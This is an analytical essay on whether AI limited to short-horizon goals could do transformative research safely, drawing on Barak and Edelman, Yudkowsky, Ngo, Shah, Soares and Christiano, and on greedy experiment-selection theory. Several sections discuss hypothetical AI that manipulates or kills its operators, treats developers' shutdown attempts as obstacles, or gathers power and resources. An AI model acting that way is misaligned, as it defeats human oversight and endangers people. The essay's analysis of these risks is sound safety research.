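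They agree, then, that some of the distant future is predictable, but they dispute whether predicting it takes great skill. In business, Barak may well be right that a simple rule captures most of what is predictable, perhaps one that anyone can follow, such as reinvesting profits. I think research is different, because the predictable part includes the laws of nature, and working out their consequences can be extremely difficult. For example, whether a reactor design will still hold together in twenty years depends on physics that will not change in the meantime. An AI that calculated this much better than people could would have an advantage at long range, even if the economy remained as hard to forecast as ever. Barak and Edelman would count that as engineering, since people can test a design before they build it. It is harder to say whether a decision to spend ten years on one type of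 reactor would also count.

### Chief executives, politicians and doctors

Barak and Edelman also look for signs that leaders need less reasoning ability than professionals. They use figures from Dal Bó and colleagues, based on tests Swedish men took on entering the army. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average man.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
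|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

They argue that if fast information processing were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests. Leaders do not, and heads of large firms score lower than doctors despite earning three times as much.

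The test scores of chief executives are the weakest evidence in the essay, and one commenter thought they supported no conclusion at all. A chief executive also needs experience, charisma, luck and kinds of cognitive ability that the test does not measure, and firms choose their leaders imperfectly. If test scores correlated with leadership ability at only 0.28, people three standard deviations above average in leadership would average 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 standard deviations above average on the test, almost exactly the figure for heads of large firms. The low average shows that other traits matter too, but a higher score would still make each leader better, other things being equal.

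The table also contains evidence against the argument, since scores rise with firm size and the heads of the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers and judges. Another commenter cited a separate study of the Swedish data, in which executives' ability rose with their firms' assets and their own pay, though the effect was not very large. Barak and Edelman partly answer this in a footnote, arguing that firms pay their chief executives so much that it is not very plausible they could all do better by hiring cleverer ones. Edelman, speaking only for himself, accepted in the comments that this point might be the weakest in the essay. He had found little good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning, and called this a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis. He added that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI might provide the same benefit.

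Human test scores cover a narrow range. A commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, could read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day, and that an AI in his position could take in some 30 million times as much, including the record of what every customer did. If short-term systems summarize all of it for a human executive, she will either miss patterns that show only in the detail or simply accept the systems' recommendations, in which case the systems are collectively setting the strategy. This seems to me a better objection than any argument about test scores, because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is.

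### Rewards that come after many steps

Barak and Edelman have a separate argument about reinforcement learning. If the only reward comes after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading into a dead end, the chance of ever reaching the reward is

(1 − p)^H

If the chance of failure at each step is p = 5%, the system reaches the reward in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of attempts at a 10-step task, but only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of attempts at a 100-step task. The system learns very little from the failed attempts. It does not learn much from the successful 100-step attempts either, since the reward reinforces every step, including the useless ones.

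AlphaZero learned from the results of whole games because the rules allow few moves at each turn and the program can return to any position and try something else. In the real world, as Barak and Edelman note, you usually cannot go back. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short objectives, such as predicting the next token, even when people go on to use those systems for long tasks. They expect little of a system's ability to come from learning on the job. A worker reads about two million tokens a year, and they assume that future systems will train on around a trillion. By those figures, training amounts to half a million years of a worker's reading. (They give five million, which looks like a slip, but the point survives it.)

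In the comments, Barak estimated that a model needs about one correction in training for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 100 billion corrections, so developers must train it on something they can score quickly. One commenter agreed that this would hold AI back at complicated skills that people can judge only over long periods. But he thought that models trained only to predict text already know a fair amount about how events unfold over years, and that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable one to pursue distant goals.

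Someone else asked whether the argument amounted to a forecast that AI in 2026 would be unable to work by itself for long periods, and offered a bet. Barak answered with the example of a self-driving car, which he expected would eventually drive from New York to Los Angeles by handling many short stretches of road. Nobody would train it by repeating the whole trip and rewarding it only for reaching Los Angeles. The questioner thought that AI working alone for long periods would probably involve at least some training on whole tasks, after a much larger amount of ordinary training. He cited two OpenAI systems as precedents, one that browsed the web and one that played Minecraft.

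Developers later combined the two kinds of training. By 2025 and 2026 they routinely used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of a model's work, for instance by running the tests for a piece of code. The reward can come after a long series of the model's own steps. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, lists this method among four drivers of AI progress, along with larger models, better algorithms and better data.

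This changes p, the chance that a step is a wrong turn, but not Barak and Edelman's arithmetic. A system that has already learned from a trillion tokens of text makes far fewer bad moves than one that starts from nothing. At p = 0.1%, it completes 100 steps in about 90% of attempts and 1,000 steps in about 37%. Being able to undo mistakes helps just as much. Suppose each step still has a 5% chance of being a wrong turn, but the system notices nine out of ten wrong turns and backs out. Then p is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 61%. This works in software because the system can restore yesterday's version of the code in a moment, but a chemist who has used up her only sample can't go back.

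The growing length of the tasks that AI completes fits this account. METR found that by January 2026 few of its software tasks were still beyond the newest models. That result is weak evidence about training, since a model trained mostly on short pieces might also complete long tasks. It does count against the essay's expectation that AI would be most useful over a "sweet spot" of moderate length, unless the sweet spot has moved. A commenter had worried that if the horizon at which AI is useful keeps growing, a policy of building only short-term systems will limit less and less. Barak and Edelman thought that rising training costs and falling returns might for a long time keep the economical horizon far shorter than a takeover would need.

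The difficulty remains for projects that take years. If developers trained an AI to run ten-year drug programmes and rewarded it only when the drug worked, the first reward would not arrive for a decade. A thousand attempts would take ten thousand programme-years, even if six in ten succeeded. The obstacle is the time each attempt takes, which a lower p would not reduce. Developers would have to train the AI on projects of days or weeks and hope that the skill carried over to longer ones.

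Ruthenis thinks that training on verifiable rewards works only where checking is easy, that the resulting abilities do not spread to other kinds of work, and that the next jump in model size will not produce a "strategic supergenius". This is one forum user's judgement, and I would not give it much weight. A commenter on the essay took the other side, suggesting that most planning is short-range thinking about long-range questions. For example, comparing two ten-year plans might take only an afternoon. If he is right, an AI could learn much of what strategy requires without waiting ten years for a reward. He was less sure about forming new concepts or understanding a subject deeply, which may need longer training.

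### Long programmes, long plans and small advantages

A reader of Barak's blog was surprised that a scientist would describe scientists as having short-term goals. Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader also said that the best software engineers plan a program's structure far in advance, while many companies plan only for the next quarter and many politicians only for the next election.

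He seems right that job titles are a poor guide. In the exchange with Kosoy, Barak proposed a better test, which counts a strategy as purely long-term if nobody can explain it as progress on any combination of short-term measures. A project that lasts for decades does not qualify if it produces recognisable results along the way. The length of Hamilton's programme therefore does not show whether it was purely long-term. That depends on whether other mathematicians could recognise each part as progress when he published it.

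Another commenter described an agent that makes long-range plans while having only short-term aims. It writes the best plan it can for a company's long-term profit, carries out the first step, then writes a new plan. Each aim ends when the plan or the step is finished, and developers could train the agent to plan by having it imitate experts' plans. To an observer, the agent would seem to want the company to be rich in ten years. Barak and Edelman at first called this a long-term goal. When the commenter explained that the agent's reward would depend on the quality of the written plan, they agreed that it might be an interesting middle ground, though it still felt to them closer to a long-term agent.

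Such an agent is closely related to one that seeks the approval of a far-sighted overseer. If it works, short-horizon AI can devise strategy as well as carry out individual steps, and the proposal can succeed even if people plan less well than the AI. But the agent makes the essay's safety claim harder to defend. Barak and Edelman write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", yet this one might act as if it had one. The commenter thought it would not scheme in advance to seize power, but might seize it if its ordinary work had already given it enough resources. It is also unclear whether training on short tasks reliably produces short-term aims.

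Finally, an AI may not need to be much better than people at long-range planning. Instead of following an elaborate scheme, it could gather money and influence, which are useful whatever happens, and even a worse planner than a person might manage that. Barak and Edelman asked why an AI would be more likely to do this than a person using short-term AI. They would rely on what already restrains ambitious people, such as coordination among rivals and the threat of retaliation. The commenter agreed that a person might succeed this way, but regarded that as a separate problem of misuse.

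Small advantages also compound. If a firm gains 2% in size relative to an equal rival with each decision, it is about 2.7 times as large after fifty decisions. Another commenter supposed that training AI for long-range goals was worth only as much as 50% more computing power, and thought that almost everyone might still choose it. That wouldn't stop short-horizon AI from doing transformative research, but a laboratory or country using it would have to accept being somewhat slower than its competitors, or persuade them to accept the same limit.

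## The argument that breakthroughs need long-range goal-directed search

If Barak and Edelman are right, a developer who keeps AI to short-term goals gives up some speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the loss would be far greater. They argue that a breakthrough big enough to change humanity's prospects requires a powerful search through possible courses of action, one that stays directed at its target as circumstances change. They expect an AI capable of that search to be dangerous however people arrange its work. An AI incapable of it would, in their view, be safer but unable to produce the breakthrough.

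Much of their case comes from conversations that alignment researchers typed to one another in late 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky began the series in September. Ngo doubted that the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky believed, and Yudkowsky wrote his replies to address those doubts. He later asked readers not to call any of these replies his main argument. He made the same request in his discussion with Rohin Shah, another researcher, after Shah drafted a summary that did so. The replies are best read as answers to separate doubts.

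Yudkowsky had a pivotal act in mind throughout. His usual example is an AI that designs tiny self-copying machines, which melt every graphics processor on Earth so that nobody can build a more dangerous AI. He uses this example to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a proposal.

### Deep and shallow thinking

Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. A shallow pattern works on cases like those in the training data but fails on cases slightly further from them, while a deep pattern works on cases that have little in common on the surface. Someone with a shallow grasp of multiplication might know that 27 × 18 is 486 but be unable to find the area of a room 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky wanted to use that example, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown how close the two abilities are.

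Yudkowsky uses humans as his example of depth. Natural selection rewarded making good handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities also let people design cars, run nuclear reactors and prove theorems, none of which it had selected for. He concludes that an AI trained hard enough on science would probably acquire general abilities too, and could apply them to the people supervising it. He compares this to teaching a machine to drive red cars. If it became superb at driving them, it would also be able to drive blue ones it had never seen, though it might be taught to refuse. He stresses that this is only what happens by default. Someone who understood minds well enough could build almost any kind, but he doubts that anyone will understand them in time.

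How deeply a system thinks is separate from any of its horizons. It can think deeply about a problem that takes an hour, or run for a month on shallow habits. Ngo pointed out that he might plan only a few words ahead when writing a poem, yet the finished poem can be highly polished. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to search successfully, and that the danger comes from strong search. An AI that looks only one experiment ahead is therefore not necessarily weak, and a strong search over a single step could find ways to influence the person who judges it.

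Some very hard work may need little deep reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by learning a huge number of shallow patterns and searching widely with them. In comments on an essay by Ngo, he said it was quite believable that AI would prove the Riemann Hypothesis before any AI destroyed the world. Designing nanomachinery seemed to him a different order of problem. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and an outer program can choose which lemma to attempt next, as an overseer would. So even if Yudkowsky is right, short-horizon AI might surpass people at mathematics. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world, and said he would switch to proving one at once if someone found it.

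When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Yudkowsky considered whether 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute, or 600,000 an hour, might replace one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule it out, but he compared it to guessing AI's next big surprise in 2014, when driverless cars seemed a far better bet than Go. The comparison also weakens his case, because informed people misjudged which of those two tasks needed depth, and he conceded that AI tends to surprise us at tasks that need less depth than we thought. Neither man offered a way to measure a task's depth in advance.

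Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning, but disagreed about how AI would come to do it. In their exchange, he predicted that an AI's rules of thumb would gradually become less shallow until they produced such plans, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. Ngo gave a reason for expecting gradual change. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start representing them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it slowly builds a model of the world. Ngo admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky replied that one can accept all this and still doubt that models like GPT-3 will deepen as far as human thought, since earlier designs had stalled at a shallower level.

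If depth grows slowly, people may have years in which AI is good enough to help with serious research but still poor at plotting against them. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world. Carl Shulman, another participant, made a remark that suggests how both sides could be partly right. He noted that fewer mistakes per step could bring disproportionate gains in work that depends on long chains of reasoning. As with the wrong turns in Barak and Edelman's argument, a lower error rate can turn near-certain failure over a long chain into frequent success, so smooth improvement in the system could look like a leap in its results.

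Ngo and Yudkowsky struggled to find a test on which they disagreed. Ngo imagined a later GPT model holding its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be repeating points it had read or making good ones that no economist had thought of, and said that repetition would show no ability to do science. Soares has suggested a sharper test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1990 is asked what a superintelligent machine should do, to see whether it invents the indirect methods that alignment researchers later proposed for specifying a goal too complicated to write down. The same test would work for any deep idea if every trace of it could be removed from the training data, which would be laborious.

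### What inventing a technology takes

Ngo asked which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would involve. According to Ngo and Yudkowsky, the inventor must think outside the established approach and drop generalisations that shaped previous answers, and even previous questions. The inventor must also find new ways to represent the problem, work out which questions matter and plan how to answer them. Yudkowsky kept the list general because he didn't want to help anyone build an AI that could do these things.

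Suppose a team is building machines a few hundred atoms across and the moving parts keep sticking. Testing a hundred lubricants is a series of short steps that any overseer could approve. Then someone asks whether the machine needs sliding parts at all. This replaces the question the tests were meant to answer, and the team now needs a new way to describe possible designs, as well as experiments to tell the promising ones from the rest. Proposing the new question might take only an afternoon, so nothing in Yudkowsky's list rules out doing the work in short steps. But it would be hard for the overseer to know whether the new question is worth the next two years of work.

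Yudkowsky also explained why he thinks science is more dangerous to automate than proving theorems. A computer can verify a proof, but people have to read and judge a scientific result. An AI scientist must also model the real world to form hypotheses about it, and search for experiments whose results depend on which hypothesis is true. The chemist testing whether damp solvent or a spent catalyst is to blame does this in an afternoon. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the small scale matters. Ngo thought that, depending on its training, a system could have only a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky thought that the system's faculties matter, however little it uses them, and said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is hardly easier than asking for a hundred million.

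He accepted that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, would be meaningfully less dangerous, but he could think of no pivotal act it would make possible. Short-horizon AI as its advocates describe it would be riskier than such an AI, because it proposes experiments.

Training is a further obstacle, since developers can't give an AI a billion examples of inventing something in a field that doesn't exist yet. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, lacks the concepts that nanotechnology would need and, in Yudkowsky's view, any means of inventing them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to combine narrow systems in ever cleverer ways. If there were too few simulated examples, they might train another system to produce more. Yudkowsky answered that this is circular, because that system would need examples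 too.

Ngo also suggested that people could build early steam engines without relying much on deep principles, and Yudkowsky replied that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. However, Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824.

Ngo's other reply comes close to the case for linking short steps. He expected no sudden jump in what AI achieves, because at every stage people would do whatever it couldn't. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought industries made up mostly of people, plus one thing that AI does well, would make a great deal of money. But he denied that such combinations could produce an entirely new technology that requires many different abilities people lack. As he sees it, science consists of some shallow steps, many of medium depth and a few very deep ones,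 and it fails if any are missing. Whether people can supply the deep ones depends on the project, though they have evidently done so for every technology that exists.

### Effort and flashes of insight

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed where discoveries come from, and Ngo described two possibilities. Scientists may make discoveries through deliberate effort, choosing hypotheses and tests in pursuit of a goal. Or discoveries may depend on flashes of insight, which come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the real-world consequences of the ideas. If insight is what matters, an AI could supply it while people pursued the goal.

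Yudkowsky said that discovery takes effort. In his view, insights come to people who were already looking in well-chosen places, whether they chose those places deliberately or followed an intuition trained by past successes and failures. Similarly, adults can walk without planning each step because they learned from falling over as babies. He added that different abilities can look unconnected when you can't see the machinery behind them, as the hands of a watch might before someone opens the case.

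Ngo conceded that effort probably describes human scientists better, but suspected that this is because evolution has hardly adapted people to science. It has thoroughly adapted them to physical activity, where a coach can tell a player what to practise but the player relies almost entirely on trained intuition. An overseer might play the coach's role in a research project.

Yudkowsky's answer is convincing about where good intuitions come from, but it doesn't settle whether using them requires pursuing a distant goal. A rat that has learned a maze can take the right turn without forecasting. An AI might absorb much of a scientist's intuition from the written record of what worked, without training on decade-long projects of its own. This would help least in a completely new field, which has no such record, and Yudkowsky cares most about that case.

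### Nonwet water

Ngo also imagined an AI that only writes plans, which people then read and carry out. Yudkowsky compared asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist to asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan that works is a path from the present to a chosen outcome, so whatever produced it must have picked out a path that gets there. Ngo and Yudkowsky record that he thought this would hold even for a mindless time machine that emitted whichever plan was going to succeed. He later made the same comparison about requests for an AI that is weak enough to be safe but still does work powerful enough to save the world.

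Ngo replied that a planner could solve a hypothetical problem without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky granted that someone could in principle build such a system and that it might be safer. But he argued that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real situation instead, without changing the system itself. Ngo asked whether training could at least get a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% is lethal in a system that designs nanomachines, because it is enough for the system to finish the thought of killing the operators.

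Shah thought that separating plans from action helps more than this suggests. To cause a catastrophe, a written plan has to be so complicated that the people following it don't notice where it leads. That raises the level of intelligence at which the system becomes deadly, perhaps above the level needed for a pivotal act. By Shah and Yudkowsky's account, Yudkowsky replied that plans powerful enough in human hands to save the world are dangerous, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for that is strategically no different from a rock.

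Yudkowsky suspected that optimists avoid choosing between power and safety by picturing different systems at different moments. When asked how powerful their AI is, they imagine it designing nanomachinery, with megabytes of instructions that no person could check. When asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. But an AI that proposes one experiment and explains its reasons lies somewhere between the two, and his argument doesn't show that everything in between is either useless or deadly.

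Ngo's closest example of short-horizon AI was an agent trained to run experiments for a few hours or days. It would reason well over that span but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that such a limit reduces the danger, and had himself suggested restricting how much a system can attend to as one way to make a pivotal act less risky. But he doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, had gone on to handle about 4,000, and he wouldn't have been surprised by a further factor of ten. With the same hundredfold increase, an agent trained on one-day projects might stay coherent for a hundred days. He also asked what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way. Ngo proposed alignment research, though he expected the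 first results to be great wealth and many useful scientific advances.

### Holding to a target

In 2023, AI was poor at long tasks, such as an original engineering project or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and it showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, published that year, that these were more or less the same fact.

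Soares argues that because the world is large, only partly visible and full of surprises, anyone attempting a long project will meet obstacles they did not foresee. A system that drifts towards something else at each obstacle won't reach its target except by luck. To succeed reliably, it has to notice the obstacle, find a way past it and turn back towards the same target. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to say that it did if it threw out its oranges and fetched apples from the pantry. He accepts that wanting in this sense comes in degrees.

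He also claims, with less argument, that an AI's goal need not be the one its developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and admiring friends, and eventually invented birth control. An AI could likewise come out of training just as good at overcoming obstacles but pursuing a goal nobody chose. If its developers then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle to overcome.

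Soares himself called the post vague. A reviewer who also wrote *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* agreed that AI able to complete long tasks tends to show goal-like behaviour, but thought the post ignored three well-known ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the task. Developers could design its desires so that betrayal never appeals to it. Or people could stay in the loop and avoid building AI that completes long tasks by itself, as advocates of short-horizon AI propose.

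Soares also argues that an AI could not hand over a complete plan for people to follow. He considers a plan meant to replace a biologist, which would need instructions for every possible result of every experiment. If the project takes twenty experiments and each can come out three ways, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. Surprising results also make a biologist rethink what she is studying. She only has to do this for the results that occur, but the plan's writer would have to do it in advance for every result that might. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game begins for the same reason. A working plan therefore has to include somebody who reasons as the results come in.

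If nobody can write the plan in advance, every long project proceeds step by step, whoever runs it. The argument therefore supports part of the proposal to use AI that plans only short steps, even though it might seem to be an objection. It doesn't settle who keeps track of the long-range goal between steps. The human overseer could do it, although Soares would still regard a person and an AI replanning together as a single planner.

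### Asking again at every step

Paul Christiano, who devised approval-directed agents, objected that a system can be good at answering the question "Which action would bring about the most X?" without wanting X. You could test whether it wants X by asking it about Y instead and seeing whether it still works towards X. Another commenter went further and asked why people couldn't ask again whenever something new happened. He imagined a six-month project run much like the lidar example, with a person rating each hour of the AI's work. He thought an AI trained this way would be much more likely to want its rater to think well of its latest action than to want the distant outcome. He conceded that it might perform worse than an AI trained on the outcome itself, but thought it unclear whether the difference would be very large.

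Soares had already considered an AI that receives each new observation and returns only the next action. He worried that, by default, the action would make no sense to the people carrying it out. They would then be following a strategy they couldn't see, and calling the AI an adviser would give them false comfort. This worry is much weaker if people can check the steps. An overseer who rejects any step she doesn't understand is no longer following the AI's hidden strategy, although she may be following a worse one.

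Christiano also objected that Soares used "wanting" in two senses. Language models already meet the behaviourist definition, because they suggest ways around obstacles when someone asks how to achieve X. But a user can change what they work towards by changing the request, whereas the usual arguments about danger need an AI whose aims people can neither control nor test. Christiano thought Soares's argument got most of its force from switching between these senses. One commenter replied that wanting is a matter of degree and that control is better treated as a separate question. Another pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long plans but does nothing if you tip over the board.

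Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks the risk is greatest in systems that earn high reward across many kinds of situations, since they may come to want the reward or something that reliably accompanies it. He sees no special connection between wanting things and doing long tasks. He also challenged Soares to name a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things, and suspected that Soares would still be making the argument after AI had made research and development ten times faster. The challenge has become harder to avoid now that models complete far longer software tasks than they could in 2023.

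A company can spend ten years developing an aircraft while most of its employees aim at little more than satisfying a manager this month. Someone used companies to argue that the parts of a system need no long-term goals. A critic answered that employees do want to please their bosses. The reply was that this isn't a *long-term* want, and that how far ahead a want reaches matters a great deal for how dangerous a system is. The comparison is limited because most companies also have a few people at the top who think about the aircraft.

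### Many short-lived reasoners

Christiano's amplification scheme would replace some long-term thinking with many assistants who each work for an hour. In 2018 Yudkowsky objected that many short-lived reasoners may not be able to do the work of one great researcher. The scheme's third round combines more than six months of full-time work. A physicist who spends six months on a problem develops new ideas that help her decide what to ask next, whereas the assistants produce a collection of notes. If the notes take more than an hour to understand, the next assistant can't use them, and adding assistants doesn't help.

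Christiano's answer relies on dividing the work further. An assistant who can't follow a definition can pass it on as a new question, and he hopes that enough reasoners above a certain level of competence could carry out any line of thought this way. Distillation should also help, because each new model absorbs some of what the previous group worked out together, so later assistants don't start as novices. But distillation can only pass on understanding that the group reached.

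By 2021 Yudkowsky gave amplification no weight because he thought it unlikely to exist before the world ended. He was more sympathetic to limiting the tasks themselves. In comments on Ngo's essay, he partly accepted what Ngo wrote about training AI with a combination of limited tasks, human feedback and amplification, but attributed all of the benefit to the limits on the tasks. Ngo thought most of the risk of catastrophe came from AI trained by open-ended reinforcement learning, and he considered that danger a long way off, mainly because feedback on long real-world projects arrives slowly.

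### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree about how much consequentialist reasoning has to take place inside the AI. Neither side claims that plans with enormous effects can do without such reasoning, or that anyone can write out a long research project in advance. Christiano and Ngo think people can be responsible for the long-term goal while the AI does difficult thinking over short horizons. Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't be able to evaluate the most important steps, so the overseer must either reject them or trust the AI's judgement about where they lead.

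Researchers also disagree about what else an AI could do once it could form new concepts in an unfamiliar field. Yudkowsky expects that, by default, such an AI could also understand and manipulate its overseers. Ngo and Shah expect a useful interval before an AI can do this, but neither side has measured how long it would be. Christiano also doubts that doing long tasks well gives an AI goals that people can't change with a new instruction.

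Much of the disagreement is about how large an achievement is in question. Yudkowsky accepts that limited AI could prove famous theorems and earn companies billions, but objects that none of this would be a pivotal act. That objection alone does not rule out limited AI greatly accelerating research, which is a lower bar.

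## When choosing the best next experiment falls short

Suppose a laboratory can run twenty experiments and always chooses the one that looks best at the moment. After each result, it revises its beliefs and chooses again, without planning two experiments ahead. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much such a laboratory would lose compared with one that plans all twenty experiments. Decision theory lets us calculate the loss for some kinds of research and show that it has no upper limit for others.

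### When returns diminish

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, worked out a condition under which the greedy rule does well. Write Δ(e | ψ) for the value that experiment e can be expected to add once the laboratory has the results ψ. The condition, called adaptive submodularity, is

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains every result in ψ and possibly more. In other words, nothing the laboratory learns in the meantime makes an experiment it hasn't run yet more valuable. If this holds, and no experiment is ever expected to do harm, the greedy rule achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan achieves with the same number of experiments.

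To see where the 63% comes from, suppose the best plan has k experiments. At any point, carrying out that plan would close the remaining gap to the best total. Because returns diminish, the k experiments together cannot add more than the sum of what each would add now, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy rule picks that one or a better one. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

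The greedy rule can miss the best overall plan. Suppose two smoke detectors have to cover twelve rooms in a row, and the possible positions cover rooms 3 to 10, rooms 1 to 6 and rooms 7 to 12. The greedy rule starts with rooms 3 to 10 because that position covers the most, and can then add only two more rooms. A planner that compares pairs of positions covers all twelve. But Golovin and Krause note that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result on every problem of this kind. A far-sighted AI might do better on a particular problem, but it couldn't guarantee that it would.

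The guarantee also holds in a weaker form when the steps are scored imperfectly, as they may be if a person scores them. If every chosen step is at least half as good as the best one available, the guaranteed share falls to 1 − e^(−1/2), about 39%. Taking twice as many steps restores it to 63%. So an AI that makes it easy to take more steps can make up for some lack of foresight, as long as returns diminish.

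Much ordinary experimentation is like this. Golovin and Krause show that the condition holds for finding the one true hypothesis among many, provided the tests are free of noise and value is measured by how much probability they have ruled out. To find the lowest of a thousand doses at which a drug works, the greedy rule tests the middle dose, then the middle of the remaining half, and finishes in about ten tests. A laboratory that fixed the order of its tests in advance would need at least 125 on average. Golovin and Krause's guarantee is much weaker when the goal is to reach certainty with the fewest tests. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, it ensures that the greedy rule needs at most about sixty times as many tests as the best plan, although they expect such guarantees to be loose in practice.

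Many programs that choose measurements look only one step ahead. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) lists a one-step information rule among the most common methods for deciding what to measure next and reports that it often performs well. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) says that many learning problems are particularly well suited to looking one step ahead.

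A commenter on *two small experiments on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post about a language model, made the same case for AI research. Someone had argued that research involves planning, because a good researcher forms theories about why some neural network designs work and looks for efficient ways to test them. The commenter answered that this means looking about one step ahead. Planning further would mean refining theories about results that don't exist yet, most of which never will, and the effort would be better spent collecting real data. The commenter thought long plans were useful for reaching a known goal but of little use for finding out what the goal should be.

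This argument is persuasive when experiments are cheap and all of them are available from the start. But it relies on results being hard to predict, and it is often much easier to predict what an instrument will make possible than what it will find. An astronomer who builds a larger telescope doesn't know what she will see, but she can calculate how faint an object the telescope will detect.

### Steps that are worth more together

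Golovin and Krause's condition fails when an experiment depends on an instrument that the laboratory must build first. The experiment is impossible without the instrument and may be very valuable with it, so building the instrument can raise the experiment's value. The instrument is worth nothing if nobody uses it. Golovin and Krause describe their theory as suited to problems without such synergies.

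Measurements can also be useful only in combination, even when nothing has to be built. Suppose a very precise scale has a large, unknown zero error. Weighing a sample on it reveals little, and weighing a standard kilogram reveals nothing about the sample, but together they give the sample's weight almost exactly. Someone who judges each weighing separately might do neither. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes the same fault in diagnostic software, which may stop gathering evidence because no single observation is worth making, even though a pair would be.

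*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (October 2026) studies experiments that reveal which of several hidden rules governs an environment. In one very small example, the informative experiment was to choose the first of the available options and then the second. Neither choice gave any information alone, so a greedy method, which picks the most informative next step, could find the sequence only by luck, and it never did in the reported runs. A search through whole sequences found it.

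Short-sighted choices can also keep a whole community from learning efficiently. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) models short-lived agents who choose one after another from many sources of information and pass what they learn to their successors. In some cases the community eventually learns as fast as possible, but in others it keeps returning to poor sources, because the better ones are useful only in combination and no agent gains by consulting the first of them. A series of short-horizon AIs with no overseer could easily get stuck in the same way.

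Fields of research are hard to sort in advance into those where the greedy rule works and those where it doesn't. According to *All Substitution Is Local* (2026), two sources of information can replace or reinforce each other, depending on what the decision-maker currently believes. A laboratory may therefore do well planning one step at a time for a year and then have to plan two steps together.

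Even when steps depend on each other, long-range planning does not always help. Golovin and Krause imagine a treasure hunt in which groups of clues together encode the treasure's location in a complicated way. They prove, under another standard assumption about computation, that no fast algorithm, greedy or far-sighted, can come near the best plan on all such problems, even with a much larger budget. Planning ahead gives the clearest advantage when the dependence between steps is simple enough to work out, as it usually is with an instrument.

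### Two months spent on an instrument

Suppose a laboratory has four months to answer a question. Its existing test has a 5% chance of answering it in any month, so four months of testing would have about an 18.5% chance of success (1 − 0.95⁴). The laboratory could instead spend two months building an instrument with a 30% chance of answering the question in each month of use. Using it for the remaining two months would give a 51% chance of success (1 − 0.7²).

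How the choice looks depends on how many months ahead the planner counts:

| Months counted | Chance of an answer by testing | Chance of an answer by building first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 30% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 51% |

A planner that looks one or two months ahead runs the existing test instead of building the instrument. It makes the same choice each month, so it never starts building, however often it replans. A planner that looks three months ahead starts building at once. Faster testing could make up for the short-sighted planner's mistake, but to match the instrument, the laboratory would have to do fourteen months' worth of the existing test in the four months.

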